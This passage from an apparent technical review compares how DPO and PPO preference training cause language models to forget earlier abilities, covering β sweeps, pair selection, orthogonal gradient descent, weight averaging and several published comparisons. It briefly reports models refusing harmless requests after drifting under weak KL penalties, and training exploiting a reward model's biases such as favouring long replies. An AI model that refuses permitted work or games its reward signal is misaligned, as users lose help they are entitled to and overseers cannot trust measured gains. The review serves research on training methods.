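Selective updates would also mostly disappear, because eight replies to a chat prompt almost never get the same score from a reward model, whereas eight answers to a mathematics problem can easily all get a reward of 0. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If a group has two replies with scores of 1.00 and 1.01, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0 and 10.

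DPO and PPO have the same target when the conditions for their equivalence hold, so they also resemble Piskorz and colleagues' two kinds of distillation more than they resemble SFT and GRPO. On-policy data could still help PPO when the preference pairs have poor coverage, because PPO applies its KL penalty to samples drawn from the model during training. This would differ from the effect in *RL's Razor*, where GRPO was trained without a KL penalty.

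The few studies that test DPO itself suggest that it forgets less than SFT, although both use offline data. *Thomson* (2026) reports that plain SFT quickly damaged general abilities even with older data mixed in, while DPO was much more robust, so the separate SFT stage was dropped. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model underwent continued pretraining and then a variant of DPO. Only about a ninth of the total decline on six general benchmarks occurred in the DPO stage. But half of the data in that stage was general preference data, which would have protected old abilities under any method.

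*CapTrack* (2026), a test suite for forgetting, has the most direct comparison of DPO with an on-policy method. It includes GRPO runs with a learned reward on legal data, using three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. GRPO's scores fell by about 4% on average, comparable to DPO's, with larger drops in following instructions and required formats. *CapTrack* attributes both methods' greater stability than SFT to their ties to a reference policy. If on-policy data were the main protection against forgetting, GRPO should have forgotten clearly less than DPO. But these runs are preliminary and cover one domain, and the similar average forgetting would be stronger evidence if both methods had also learned the legal task equally well.

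## Settings that change how much each method forgets

The same method can make a model forget a little or a lot, depending on its settings. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the same chat model with DPO on different parts of one preference dataset. The model's average score on five general tests fell by 5.35 points after training on all the pairs and by 0.86 points after training on a selected 5% of them. A single run of DPO or PPO therefore measures forgetting for only one configuration of the method.

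### β and the learning rate

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) measured how β affects short DPO runs. It used three 7-billion-parameter base models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) and 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run took 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step, and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

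Pollanen tested the models on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. The score is a difference in log-probability per token, and a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. The table gives Mistral-7B's average scores at seven of the settings.

| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 4.25 |
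| 0.002 | −0.64 | 2.75 | −0.13 | 5.12 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 3.61 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | −1.00 | 3.83 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 3.66 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | −1.09 | 3.67 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 2.02 |

The logic score was positive at only three of the 13 settings. Pollanen calls this a phase transition and found nothing like it in the other two models. But seed noise makes the transition doubtful. Over five seeds at β = 0.006, the logic score had a standard deviation of 0.13, about as large as the positive scores in the table. At β = 0.01, Mistral also got only one of the three logic probes right, but its high score on that probe outweighed the two failures.

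The probes for false claims show more clearly that a single run can be unreliable. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored 1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 over five seeds with the same settings. The fall in the format score is too large to be explained by the seed noise Pollanen measured, although the high value at β = 0.0005 comes from one run. Pollanen compares the trained models only with one another, not with the models before training, so the scores show that β affects abilities but not how much any run forgot.

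Authors also interpret β differently, so it helps to check which meaning a paper uses. Pollanen calls a higher β "higher alignment pressure", while Kim and colleagues, like most authors, treat it as a stronger tie to the reference policy. Both descriptions have a basis, because β multiplies the gradient of every pair, but a higher β also makes a pair lose its influence at a smaller margin.

For LLaMA-2-7B, the final DPO margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 settings, so choosing the β with the largest margin would tend to select a model that is weak at logic. Margins from runs with different β are also hard to compare, because DPO code usually calculates the margin by multiplying the log-ratio gap by β. If Pollanen's code does so, Mistral's margin of 3.8 at β = 0.002 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 1,900, and its margin of 8.3 at β = 0.1 corresponds to a gap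 of 83.

Pollanen also claims that damage from a high β persists after β is lowered. Over five seeds, 200 steps at β = 0.01 gave an average logic score of 0.29. When 200 steps at β = 0.02 came first, the score was −0.12 (p = 0.032). But the two-stage runs trained for twice as long, and Pollanen ran no control with 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra training could explain the whole difference.

In the same work, Pollanen trained LLaMA-2-7B at three learning rates, the highest 20 times the lowest, and three values of β. The logic score was negative in all nine runs, each with one seed, so a higher learning rate didn't repair the model's logic. The test doesn't show whether a lower learning rate would have protected other abilities, as it did in the SFT experiments of Joshi and colleagues.

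Lin and colleagues tested PPO's KL penalty as a remedy for forgetting. They found, much as with other remedies, that protecting old abilities reduces reward and that averaging the weights of the trained model and the reference policy gives a better trade-off. InstructGPT's sweep of β also suggests a trade-off between reward and old abilities.

### Which preference pairs cause forgetting

Kim and colleagues looked for features of a preference pair that predict harm to old abilities, and chose three.

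- The reference margin is the chosen reply's average log-probability per token under the reference policy, minus the rejected reply's. If it is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen reply and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong existing preference.
- The length difference is the number of tokens in the chosen reply minus the number in the rejected one. Suppose these numbers are 200 and 100. Raising the log-probability of every token in both replies by 0.01 widens the margin by 1, although the change doesn't favour the content of either reply.
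- The word overlap is the similarity between the pair's prompt and chosen reply and a sample of general test data. Kim and colleagues measured it with TF-IDF, a method that compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, was split into fifths by each feature in turn, and a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on each fifth. Each cell in the table below shows forgetting, then alignment gain, both in points. Alignment gain is the increase in the share of held-out pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen reply than to the rejected one.

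| Fifth of the data | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The pairs with the most extreme reference margins caused by far the most forgetting and taught the model the least, so dropping them should reduce forgetting and improve learning. Large length differences were also associated with more forgetting, though less consistently. High word overlap reduced the gain but didn't increase forgetting. This contradicts part of Kim and colleagues' own theory, which predicts that pairs resembling the general data interfere with old abilities.

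Their selection method, BALIGN, rescales the three risk scores to a common range, adds them with a weight on word overlap, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. For Llama, a positive reference margin counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size. Yang and colleagues had worried about negative margins, where the reference policy favours the rejected reply. The next table shows forgetting and gain for BALIGN, training on all pairs, and training on a random 5%.

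| Model and preference data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the reduction in forgetting comes from training less. Three passes over all the helpfulness pairs take about 1,030 updates, while three passes over 5% of them take about 50. Training on a random 5% at least halved forgetting in every row, but it also reduced the gain. BALIGN's clearest advantage over random selection is that it kept or increased the gain.

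The number of pairs doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets either. Another method, Selective DPO, also kept 5% of the pairs, but with Llama on the helpfulness data it lost 5.18 points, nearly as many as training on all the pairs. It also had the largest gain in that comparison, 5.64 points.

The design favours BALIGN because Kim and colleagues took the sample for the word-overlap score from the same benchmarks they tested on, and tuned its settings on held-out validation data. Some of the differences are also small. BALIGN's lead over random selection on Llama's harmlessness data is 0.15 points, while solving one more of HumanEval's 164 problems raises the average of the five tests by 0.12.

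Kim and colleagues also varied β from 0.01 to 0.5. As usual, a lower β generally increased both gain and forgetting. BALIGN had the best trade-off between the two across the range.

### Keeping the chosen replies likely

Likelihood displacement could make a model forget any useful knowledge in the chosen replies. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2024), Won, Kim and Kim tested whether this explains forgetting. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 on examples, then trained it with DPO for five passes over Magpie-Pro, a preference dataset, at four values of β. They measured forgetting as the average percentage drop on eight tests from the model's scores before DPO, counting any improvement as zero. The further the likelihood of the chosen replies fell, the more the model forgot. But a lower β could have caused both changes, so the correlation doesn't show that the drop in likelihood caused the forgetting.

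Their remedy, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), changes the direction of each update. Let *a* be the direction that most increases the log-probability of the chosen replies, and *b* the same for the rejected ones. OGD moves the weights along

$$d=a-\frac{\max(0,\ a\cdot b)}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b$$

If a step along *a* would also make the rejected replies more probable, this formula removes the part of *a* that does so. For example, a model with two weights might have *a* = (1, 1) and *b* = (3, 1). DPO moves along *a* − *b* = (−2, 0), which lowers the log-probability of the chosen replies at a rate of 2 and that of the rejected replies at a rate of 6. OGD moves along (−0.2, 0.6), which raises the log-probability of the chosen replies at a rate of 0.4 and leaves that of the rejected replies unchanged. These results hold exactly only for tiny steps on the full dataset, but the chosen replies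 became more likely in all of Won and colleagues' OGD runs.

The table gives results for each run's best checkpoint on Arena-Hard, an automatic test of chat quality. Magpie-Air is a related preference dataset.

| Data and method | Passes | Arena-Hard win rate | Average drop on old tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, DPO, β = 0.2 | 1 | 23.8% | 14.6% |
| Magpie-Pro, DPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 26.8% | 19.3% |
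| Magpie-Pro, DPO, β = 0.05 | 1 | 27.4% | 22.6% |
| Magpie-Pro, OGD | 5 | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| Magpie-Air, DPO, β = 0.2 | 3 | 30.2% | 12.7% |
| Magpie-Air, DPO, β = 0.1 | 4 | 30.5% | 19.5% |
| Magpie-Air, DPO, β = 0.05 | 1 | 32.6% | 12.6% |
| Magpie-Air, OGD | 5 | 27.1% | 2.6% |

On Magpie-Pro, OGD nearly eliminated forgetting with a win rate close to DPO's. On Magpie-Air, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate (24.6% to 29.2%) is entirely below the best DPO model's (31.1% to 35.1%), so some of the protection came from giving up chat quality. Won and colleagues didn't test plain SFT on the chosen replies. Since OGD always raises the probability of those replies, SFT might have achieved much of the same effect.

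The Magpie-Air rows also show that β and training length have to be considered together. One pass with β = 0.05 gave a higher win rate and less forgetting than four passes with β = 0.1, which a comparison that matched only β would not have shown.

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is simpler than OGD, but it doesn't prevent all forgetting. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports eight runs that train Qwen3.5-4B with such a loss on 549 pairs about company filings, each run with a different seed. The loss divides every log-probability by the length of the reply. The three test tasks have 160 questions each.

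| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −3.8 to +2.5 points |
| Writing a call to a software tool | 98.8% | 95.2% | −6.3 to −1.9 points |
| Assigning one of five labels to a query | 93.8% | 63.6% | −45.0 to −16.9 points |

When the probability of chosen replies was held steady, over 96% of the growth in the margin came from rejected replies becoming less probable. The model still lost 30 points on the labelling task, so chosen replies becoming less probable can't be the only cause of forgetting.

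Format may have mattered more. In about two thirds of the pairs, the chosen reply was an analysis of around 200 words, while the labelling task requires only a label and had no examples among the pairs. However, extraction also had no examples and barely got worse, and tool calls had examples but still got slightly worse. Three tasks are too few to separate format from other explanations.

Midway through training, labelling accuracy had fallen to 58.7%, and 19.6% of the model's answers broke the required format, mostly by using invented labels. By the end, 10.6% broke the format, but the model more often chose a wrong label from the five permitted. Accuracy on the extraction task also appeared to fall midway, to 61.6%, because the scorer required an exact match. It was 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer.

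### Supervised training alongside preference training

An SFT term can also use examples from outside the preference data. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that training in separate stages causes forgetting because the later stage's loss does not protect what the model learned in the earlier stage. They doubt that the KL penalty can prevent this, since preference prompts differ from SFT prompts.

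Suppose, for example, that a model has one weight θ, an SFT loss of (θ + 1)² and a DPO loss of (θ − 1)². If DPO comes last and runs to convergence, θ reaches 1, where the DPO loss is 0 and the SFT loss is 4. Alternating between the two losses with small steps keeps θ near 0, where each loss is 1 and the total is 2 instead of 4.

Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets, training with DPO and SFT in sequence stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between them, however long it runs. With alternating updates, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to log *T*/√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps. The proofs use a simplified model, and the one for sequential training assumes that DPO comes first and SFT second, the reverse of the usual order. The model in that proof therefore forgets its preference training rather than its older abilities.

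ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT are two ways to alternate between DPO and SFT updates. ALRIGHT chooses a DPO update with a fixed probability at each step and an SFT update otherwise. MAXRIGHT calculates both losses and trains on the one that is further from its minimum, after weighting. Both need less memory than simple mixing, which has to hold the computations for two gradients at once. At best, the methods raised Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 3% and its win rate on the preference data by 31%, compared with training in sequence.

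InstructGPT's PPO-ptx does something similar for PPO by replaying pretraining text, which restored most of the lost abilities. Lin and colleagues had less success with replay. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data are public, and replayed up to four times as much of that data as they used for RLHF. On two of three benchmarks, replay still did worse than averaging the model's weights. They suspect the sample was too small, at about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The two findings are compatible because InstructGPT compared replay with plain PPO, not with another remedy.

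### Averaging the weights

Model averaging takes place after preference training. If θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the reference policy's weights and θ for the trained model's, the averaged model has the weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

With α = 0.2, for example, every weight moves a fifth of the way from its old value to its new one. Averaging needs no further training, so varying α from 0 to 1 gives a series of points on the trade-off curve from one trained model.

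Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights, and distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the reference policy's outputs. All of these reduced both forgetting and reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the others across a range of settings.

Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the old abilities. Lin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of task use the same basic features in these layers, such as representations of words, so combining two versions gives each task more features to draw on. Their theory covers a simplified classifier rather than a language model. They also developed heterogeneous model averaging, which gives different blocks of layers their own α, and found that it improved the trade-off further. They ran further tests with DPO and PPO.

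### Remedies open to both methods

Most of these remedies work with either DPO or PPO, though not always in the same way.

| Remedy | With DPO | With PPO-based RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Higher β | Limits the margin on stored pairs | Penalises drift on sampled replies |
| Lower learning rate or fewer updates | Available | Available |
| SFT or pretraining data during training | Extra loss term or alternating updates | Extra loss term or alternating updates |
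| Model averaging | Available after training | Available after training |
| Removing risky pairs | Removes their updates to the model | Changes only the reward model |
| OGD | Available | No direct counterpart, since PPO updates on sampled replies |

Kim and colleagues tested only DPO, and the reasoning behind BALIGN doesn't apply to PPO because it concerns the DPO gradient. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs might score replies less accurately, which could increase forgetting or reduce the gain.

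Using a remedy for forgetting with only one method can reverse the result of a comparison. On the helpfulness data, Llama lost 5.35 points on Kim and colleagues' five tests after DPO on all the pairs, and 0.86 points after DPO with BALIGN. If it lost 2 points after PPO, PPO would cause less forgetting than DPO on all the pairs but more than DPO with BALIGN.

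## What published comparisons of DPO and PPO found

Most published comparisons of DPO and PPO measure which method produces the better assistant, and few measure what the model lost in training. Lin and colleagues tested for such losses with both methods on the same model. They warn that one of their results isn't a fair comparison, for reasons that also apply to later studies.

### RSF, DPO and PPO on one plot

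Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B with DPO and PPO as well as RSF, and plotted the three methods' trade-offs between reward and old abilities together. RSF was consistently better than DPO, but they call this "not a fair comparison since DPO does not directly optimize for the reward". They draw no conclusion about PPO, so the result is not evidence that PPO forgets more or less than DPO.

Their one-sentence warning could refer to the judge, the objectives or the training data. Of these, only a problem with the judge would clearly be a flaw in the test.

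The plot measures alignment gain with the same reward model that RSF and PPO trained on. If 32 replies to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors, the top score will be about two standard deviations above the average. If the errors follow a pattern, such as higher scores for long replies, RSF learns the pattern and its measured gain rises even though its replies are no better. DPO never trains on these scores, so it can pick up only the biases in the preference pairs, which the reward model may share. Lin and colleagues used outside judges only to check model averaging on published models.

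The objectives also differ. DPO's loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, while RSF as they ran it has none, so its drift depends on how many rounds it runs. If a model learned the selected replies perfectly, one round with 32 replies per prompt would move it by a KL divergence of at most 2.5, and two rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 replies, with a divergence of up to 5.9. A comparison should include the effect of this difference because anyone choosing between RSF and DPO needs to know it. The difference makes a comparison misleading only if each method appears at a single setting, because one method may then have drifted further than the other. The objection is weaker for DPO and PPO, since their exact solutions are the same when the conditions for equivalence hold.

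DPO also trains only on stored pairs, while RSF sampled 65,536 new replies in each round (32 for each of 2,048 prompts), and a full run had ten rounds. This is another real difference between the methods, but it makes the result harder to explain. RSF's lead over DPO may come from the fresh replies, the reward model's judgements of them, or the loss, and one can't tell from the plot how much each contributes.

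### How much care each method received

Lin and colleagues also describe differences in tuning and selection that they leave out of their warning. They worked much harder on PPO than on DPO because PPO kept failing.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | One pass of SFT on the chosen replies | No such step described |
| Settings searched | Learning rate, KL coefficient, batch size, passes per batch | Three learning rates, with β mostly at 0.1 |
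| Repeated runs | Three seeds, keeping the best | None described |
| After a collapse | Restart from three iterations before the failure | Not applicable |
| Choice of checkpoint | Not specified | Lowest loss on validation pairs |

The SFT step could change both axes of the plot, because imitating the chosen replies may raise the reward and, as offline training, can also cause forgetting. A PPO result that includes this step therefore combines the effects of SFT and PPO.

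Keeping the best of three seeds raises a method's expected score, an advantage that a single DPO run doesn't have. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

The restarts made a larger difference. In the failed runs, the model suddenly began refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences, and the value model's loss rose sharply before or during the collapse. Lin and colleagues went back three iterations, replaced the value model, and trained the new one for an iteration before updating the policy again. Training usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the reward was much higher. Over more than 20 runs, they also found that the model collapsed before reaching its best reward if the KL coefficient was below 0.05. The part of PPO's trade-off curve with the weakest penalty is therefore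 missing. A user who ran PPO once without restarts might also get a much worse model than the one on the plot.

For DPO, they evaluated the model every half pass through the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came at the end of the first pass. The checkpoint from halfway through that pass had a slightly higher reward. If forgetting grew with training, as it did on translation and reading in their RSF runs, the earlier checkpoint also forgot less. Validation loss measures how well the model ranks stored replies, which can improve while the replies it writes get worse. They suspect the loss and the reward disagreed because DPO's equivalence with reward modelling requires exact optimisation.

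These choices mostly favour PPO on reward. They could favour either method on forgetting, because a model that gains more reward often forgets more.

### A smaller loss may come with a smaller gain

In their review of earlier work, Lin and colleagues write that DPO causes less alignment tax than other RLHF algorithms, and that they found the same. This seems to contradict the plot on which RSF beats DPO. Both can be true if one is about the total loss and the other is about the loss at a given gain.

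Suppose, using invented numbers, that RSF gains 4 points of reward and loses 4 points on old tests by the end of training, while DPO gains 2 and loses 2. A table of final models would favour DPO because it lost less. But if RSF had lost only 1 point when its gain was 2, a plot of the whole curves would show that RSF has the better trade-off. As an example of their findings on this point, Lin and colleagues cite their results for heterogeneous model averaging with RSF and DPO, which don't include PPO.

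They cite Li, Lin and Pei (2024), *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, for the claim about DPO. The paper studies LLaVA-1.5-13B, which answers questions about images. Its developers built it from Vicuna, a text-only chat model, and the training on images weakened its text replies. On MT-Bench, an automatic test of chat quality, LLaVA scored 5.99 and Vicuna scored 6.57.

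Li and colleagues tried to restore this ability with preference training on about 5,000 questions with images. LLaVA generated four replies to each question, and Google's Gemini model scored them. Each DPO pair matched the best reply with one that scored at least two points lower. For rejection sampling, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA once on the best replies, and for SFT they trained a copy on Gemini's own answers. The table compares these models with LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier model that another group trained with PPO. MM-Bench tests visual knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and LLaVA-Bench tests open-ended answers about images.

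| Model | MM-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.4 | 73.1 | 5.99 |
| SFT on Gemini's answers | 65.4 | 63.7 | 5.01 |
| Rejection sampling | 67.6 | 70.6 | 6.22 |
| DPO | 66.8 | 79.1 | 6.73 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 60.1 | 76.8 | 6.18 |

The DPO-trained model lost 0.6 points on MM-Bench, while the PPO-trained model scored 7.3 points below LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO has the smaller alignment tax. Their evidence that DPO did little harm is sound. The 0.6-point loss is about 28 of the test's 4,700 questions, which is small enough to be chance, and the DPO model's open-ended replies improved on both other tests.

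The evidence on PPO is much weaker. Li and colleagues give no score for the model LLaVA-RLHF started from, so the 7.3-point gap doesn't measure forgetting. LLaVA-RLHF was also trained on about 82,000 examples, including human preferences. When Li and colleagues had Gemini score 500 examples from that preference dataset, its scores correlated below 0.1 with the human choices. The two models therefore learned from almost unrelated preferences as well as by different methods.

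Rejection sampling lost nothing on MM-Bench, so the table doesn't show that DPO forgets less than every alternative. But rejection sampling improved MT-Bench by only 0.23 points, compared with 0.74 for DPO, and did worse than the starting model on LLaVA-Bench, so this is another case where the method that lost less also gained less. The tuning also favoured DPO, because Li and colleagues chose its β and learning rate by LLaVA-Bench score, whereas the SFT and rejection sampling models used LLaVA's original settings.

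Li and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected replies in some of the pairs. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.73 to 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped, and to 6.26 with half swapped. They take the decline as evidence that Gemini's labels are good. But swapping half the pairs at random removes all information about which reply is better, and the model still scored 0.27 points above LLaVA. About a third of DPO's gain may therefore be noise in a small test, or an effect of training unrelated to the preferences.

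### Tests of PPO's best performance

In 2024, the debate was mainly about performance. Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why companies had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO while DPO led many academic benchmarks. They concluded that researchers hadn't tuned PPO well enough. With their changes, including the moving reference model, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to programming contests.

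The tests measured success on the target task, not old abilities, so a model can score highest on all of them and still have forgotten more than the others. Forgetting is worth checking here because the moving reference permits more drift than a fixed one with the same β.

The most widely quoted figure from this work comes from comparing a PPO-trained model with AlphaCode-41B, an older model from a different developer, rather than with a DPO-trained model. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, the PPO-trained model, which has 34 billion parameters, solved 22.4% when it could submit 10 programs out of 1,000 samples. Xu and colleagues compare this with 16.4% for AlphaCode-41B. The 6-point gap reflects the effects of every difference between the two systems, from pretraining onwards.

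Programming is also a special case for PPO because a computer can check a program by running it. Xu and colleagues point out that a true reward, where one exists, can replace the learned reward model. PPO can then get a reliable score for every new program the model writes during training, while DPO has labels only for the programs in its dataset. A lead under these conditions doesn't show that PPO would also lead with human preferences, where it has to rely on a reward model that makes mistakes.

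For dialogue, part of DPO's difficulty came from a mismatch between the model and the data. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, whose pairs carry separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful reply if both were safe, and the safer reply otherwise. The starting model was trained on a different dataset, Alpaca, so its own replies could be quite unlike those in the pairs. DPO improved when they reduced this mismatch. Its score in such a comparison therefore depends on who wrote the replies in the pairs, which the experimenter can change.

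Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained models with each method on the same preference data. The PPO models scored higher than the DPO models by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

We can compare forgetting from these differences even without the scores from before training. If both runs start from the same model, subtracting PPO's forgetting from DPO's cancels the starting score and leaves PPO's final score minus DPO's. On the reasoning tests, DPO therefore forgot 1.3 points more than PPO, counting improvement as negative forgetting. This doesn't show that DPO damaged reasoning. With a starting score of 50, DPO might have fallen to 46 and PPO to 47.3, or DPO might have stayed at 50 while PPO rose to 51.3.

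The comparison also does not show how far each model moved towards the preferences. PPO's lead in coding might be smaller or larger if both models had made the same alignment gain. Preference training often covers safety, so a lead there may reflect a larger alignment gain rather than less forgetting. Still, using the same data for both methods removes an important source of unfairness, and the mixed result is a reason not to treat either method as better overall.

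Mixed results also fit the theory in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, in which either method can do better when the policy and reward classes are mismatched. Two careful experiments could therefore produce different but correct rankings if their reward models differed in size.

### Equal drift, with and without fresh samples

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) took more care to make their runs comparable. They argue that methods should be compared at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, which they use to measure how far training has moved the model. At each level of divergence, the method with the higher win rate is better.

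The researchers ran the IPO loss on stored pairs and on pairs sampled from the model during training, rather than comparing DPO with PPO. PPO can't easily run on stored data, and it would have added a value model as another difference. Because both kinds of run used the same loss, the main difference between them was where the pairs and their labels came from.

The experiment had four steps, which Tang and colleagues repeated on four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat.

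1. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel all the stored pairs. It stood in for human judgement from then on.
2. The offline runs trained a policy of 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. For the online runs, a smaller preference model first learned from the same relabelled pairs. The policy then sampled two replies to each prompt, and the smaller model picked the winner.
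4. The golden model compared replies from every policy with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

Online training had a better win rate at most levels of divergence and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. Its lead was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Both kinds of training over-optimised, so their win rates first rose with divergence and then fell.

Unlike in Lin and colleagues' plot, no method here was graded by the model that scored it during training, because the online runs were trained on the smaller model's judgements. The golden model isn't fully independent, since the offline policy and the smaller model were both trained on its labels, but this affected both sides equally. The tuning favoured the offline runs. Tang and colleagues varied the offline runs' learning rate, β and length of training and pooled the results, while the online runs used one fixed set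 of values. Those values came from extensive earlier tuning on the summary task, so the other three datasets give cleaner evidence.

#### Explanations that failed

Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the gap, including whether the online runs had trained on a wider range of replies. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. On most datasets this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it had trained on the same replies as the online policy. On the chat dataset it came much closer to the online policy. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs helped when the model trained on them at about the time it would have written them.

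Higher-quality replies didn't close the gap either. When both replies in each pair came from a finished online policy, with labels from the golden model, the offline policy became only slightly better than the SFT model. Using replies close to those of the SFT model, from which training started, did help, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding about mismatched data. A team that gives DPO the best replies PPO produced, to make the comparison fair, may be giving it poor training data.

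They also found that offline policies were better than online ones at telling good replies from bad, ranking 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, compared with about half for online policies. But an offline policy's accuracy had little relation to its win rate, which is another reason to doubt Lin and colleagues' use of validation loss to choose a DPO checkpoint. The chosen replies in the stored pairs became less probable in all the runs, most clearly in the offline ones.

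#### From drift to forgetting

The main results are win rates and KL divergence, and they don't measure whether the models kept their old abilities. If forgetting rises with divergence, as in *RL's Razor*, the online runs should have caused less forgetting at a given win rate, at least before over-optimisation began. However, Tang and colleagues estimated the divergence from one reply to each of 256 training prompts, so the estimate may reveal little about abilities those prompts don't exercise.

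The result also doesn't transfer directly to PPO. It is evidence for combining sampling with a learned judge, which PPO also does, but PPO adds clipping, a value model and its own sources of instability. Tang and colleagues list their controlled setting and the lack of state-of-the-art models among the study's limits. Their policies were also tiny by present standards, although the gap persisted when they tried larger ones.

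### Safety and unfamiliar prompts

In a more recent comparison, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B on the same data with DPO, PPO and two other preference methods, all starting from one SFT model. The SFT model had been trained only to follow instructions, while the preference pairs covered both instructions and safety. Most of the replies were judged by Llama-3.1-70B, which none of the methods had used in training. Its judgments agreed with human annotators' 98.4% of the time on safety, 77.6% on factual accuracy and 63.2% on conciseness.

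The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests when sampling at a low temperature, which makes replies less random. The safety pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other two datasets were new to the models.

| Test set | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 17.4% | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| BeaverTails | 57.9% | 12.6% | 18.0% |
| DataAdvisor | 91.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Both methods made the model far safer, and neither did better on every dataset. The safety improvements are alignment gains, since safety was one of the goals of the training. The DPO model's replies tended to be longer than the SFT model's, while the PPO model's tended to be shorter. The DPO model was better at offering a constructive alternative when it refused, which Janiak and colleagues connect with its longer replies.

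Their main measure of robustness is the generalisation gap, which is a model's score on prompts like those in training minus its score on unfamiliar test prompts. On AlpacaEval, one of the unfamiliar sets, the gap in factual accuracy was 14.1 points for the SFT model, 14.6 for DPO and 17.3 for PPO. The gap doesn't measure forgetting, because the SFT model had a gap before DPO or PPO training began.

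Measuring forgetting requires comparing each score with the SFT model's score on the same test. A change in the gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts doesn't measure it. If a model improves from 60 to 70 on familiar prompts and from 50 to 55 on unfamiliar ones, the gap grows from 10 to 15 points, although the model has forgotten nothing. If it loses 5 points on both, the gap stays the same. The nearest result to a comparison with the SFT model concerns the variety of replies. DPO and PPO both gave less varied replies than the SFT model on one measure, which compares the meanings of 16 replies to the same prompt. On the average of three measures, the methods differed little.

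Janiak and colleagues also raised PPO's KL penalty until the divergence stayed below 6, because beyond that point the model refused many more harmless requests. This suggests that the model lost some ability as it drifted, since it used to answer those requests. Their final table can't show this loss because they had already limited the drift of the PPO model it reports. They describe no such limit for DPO, which ran with a β of 0.1 against PPO's 0.4, so the two models may have drifted by quite different amounts.

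### What each comparison supports

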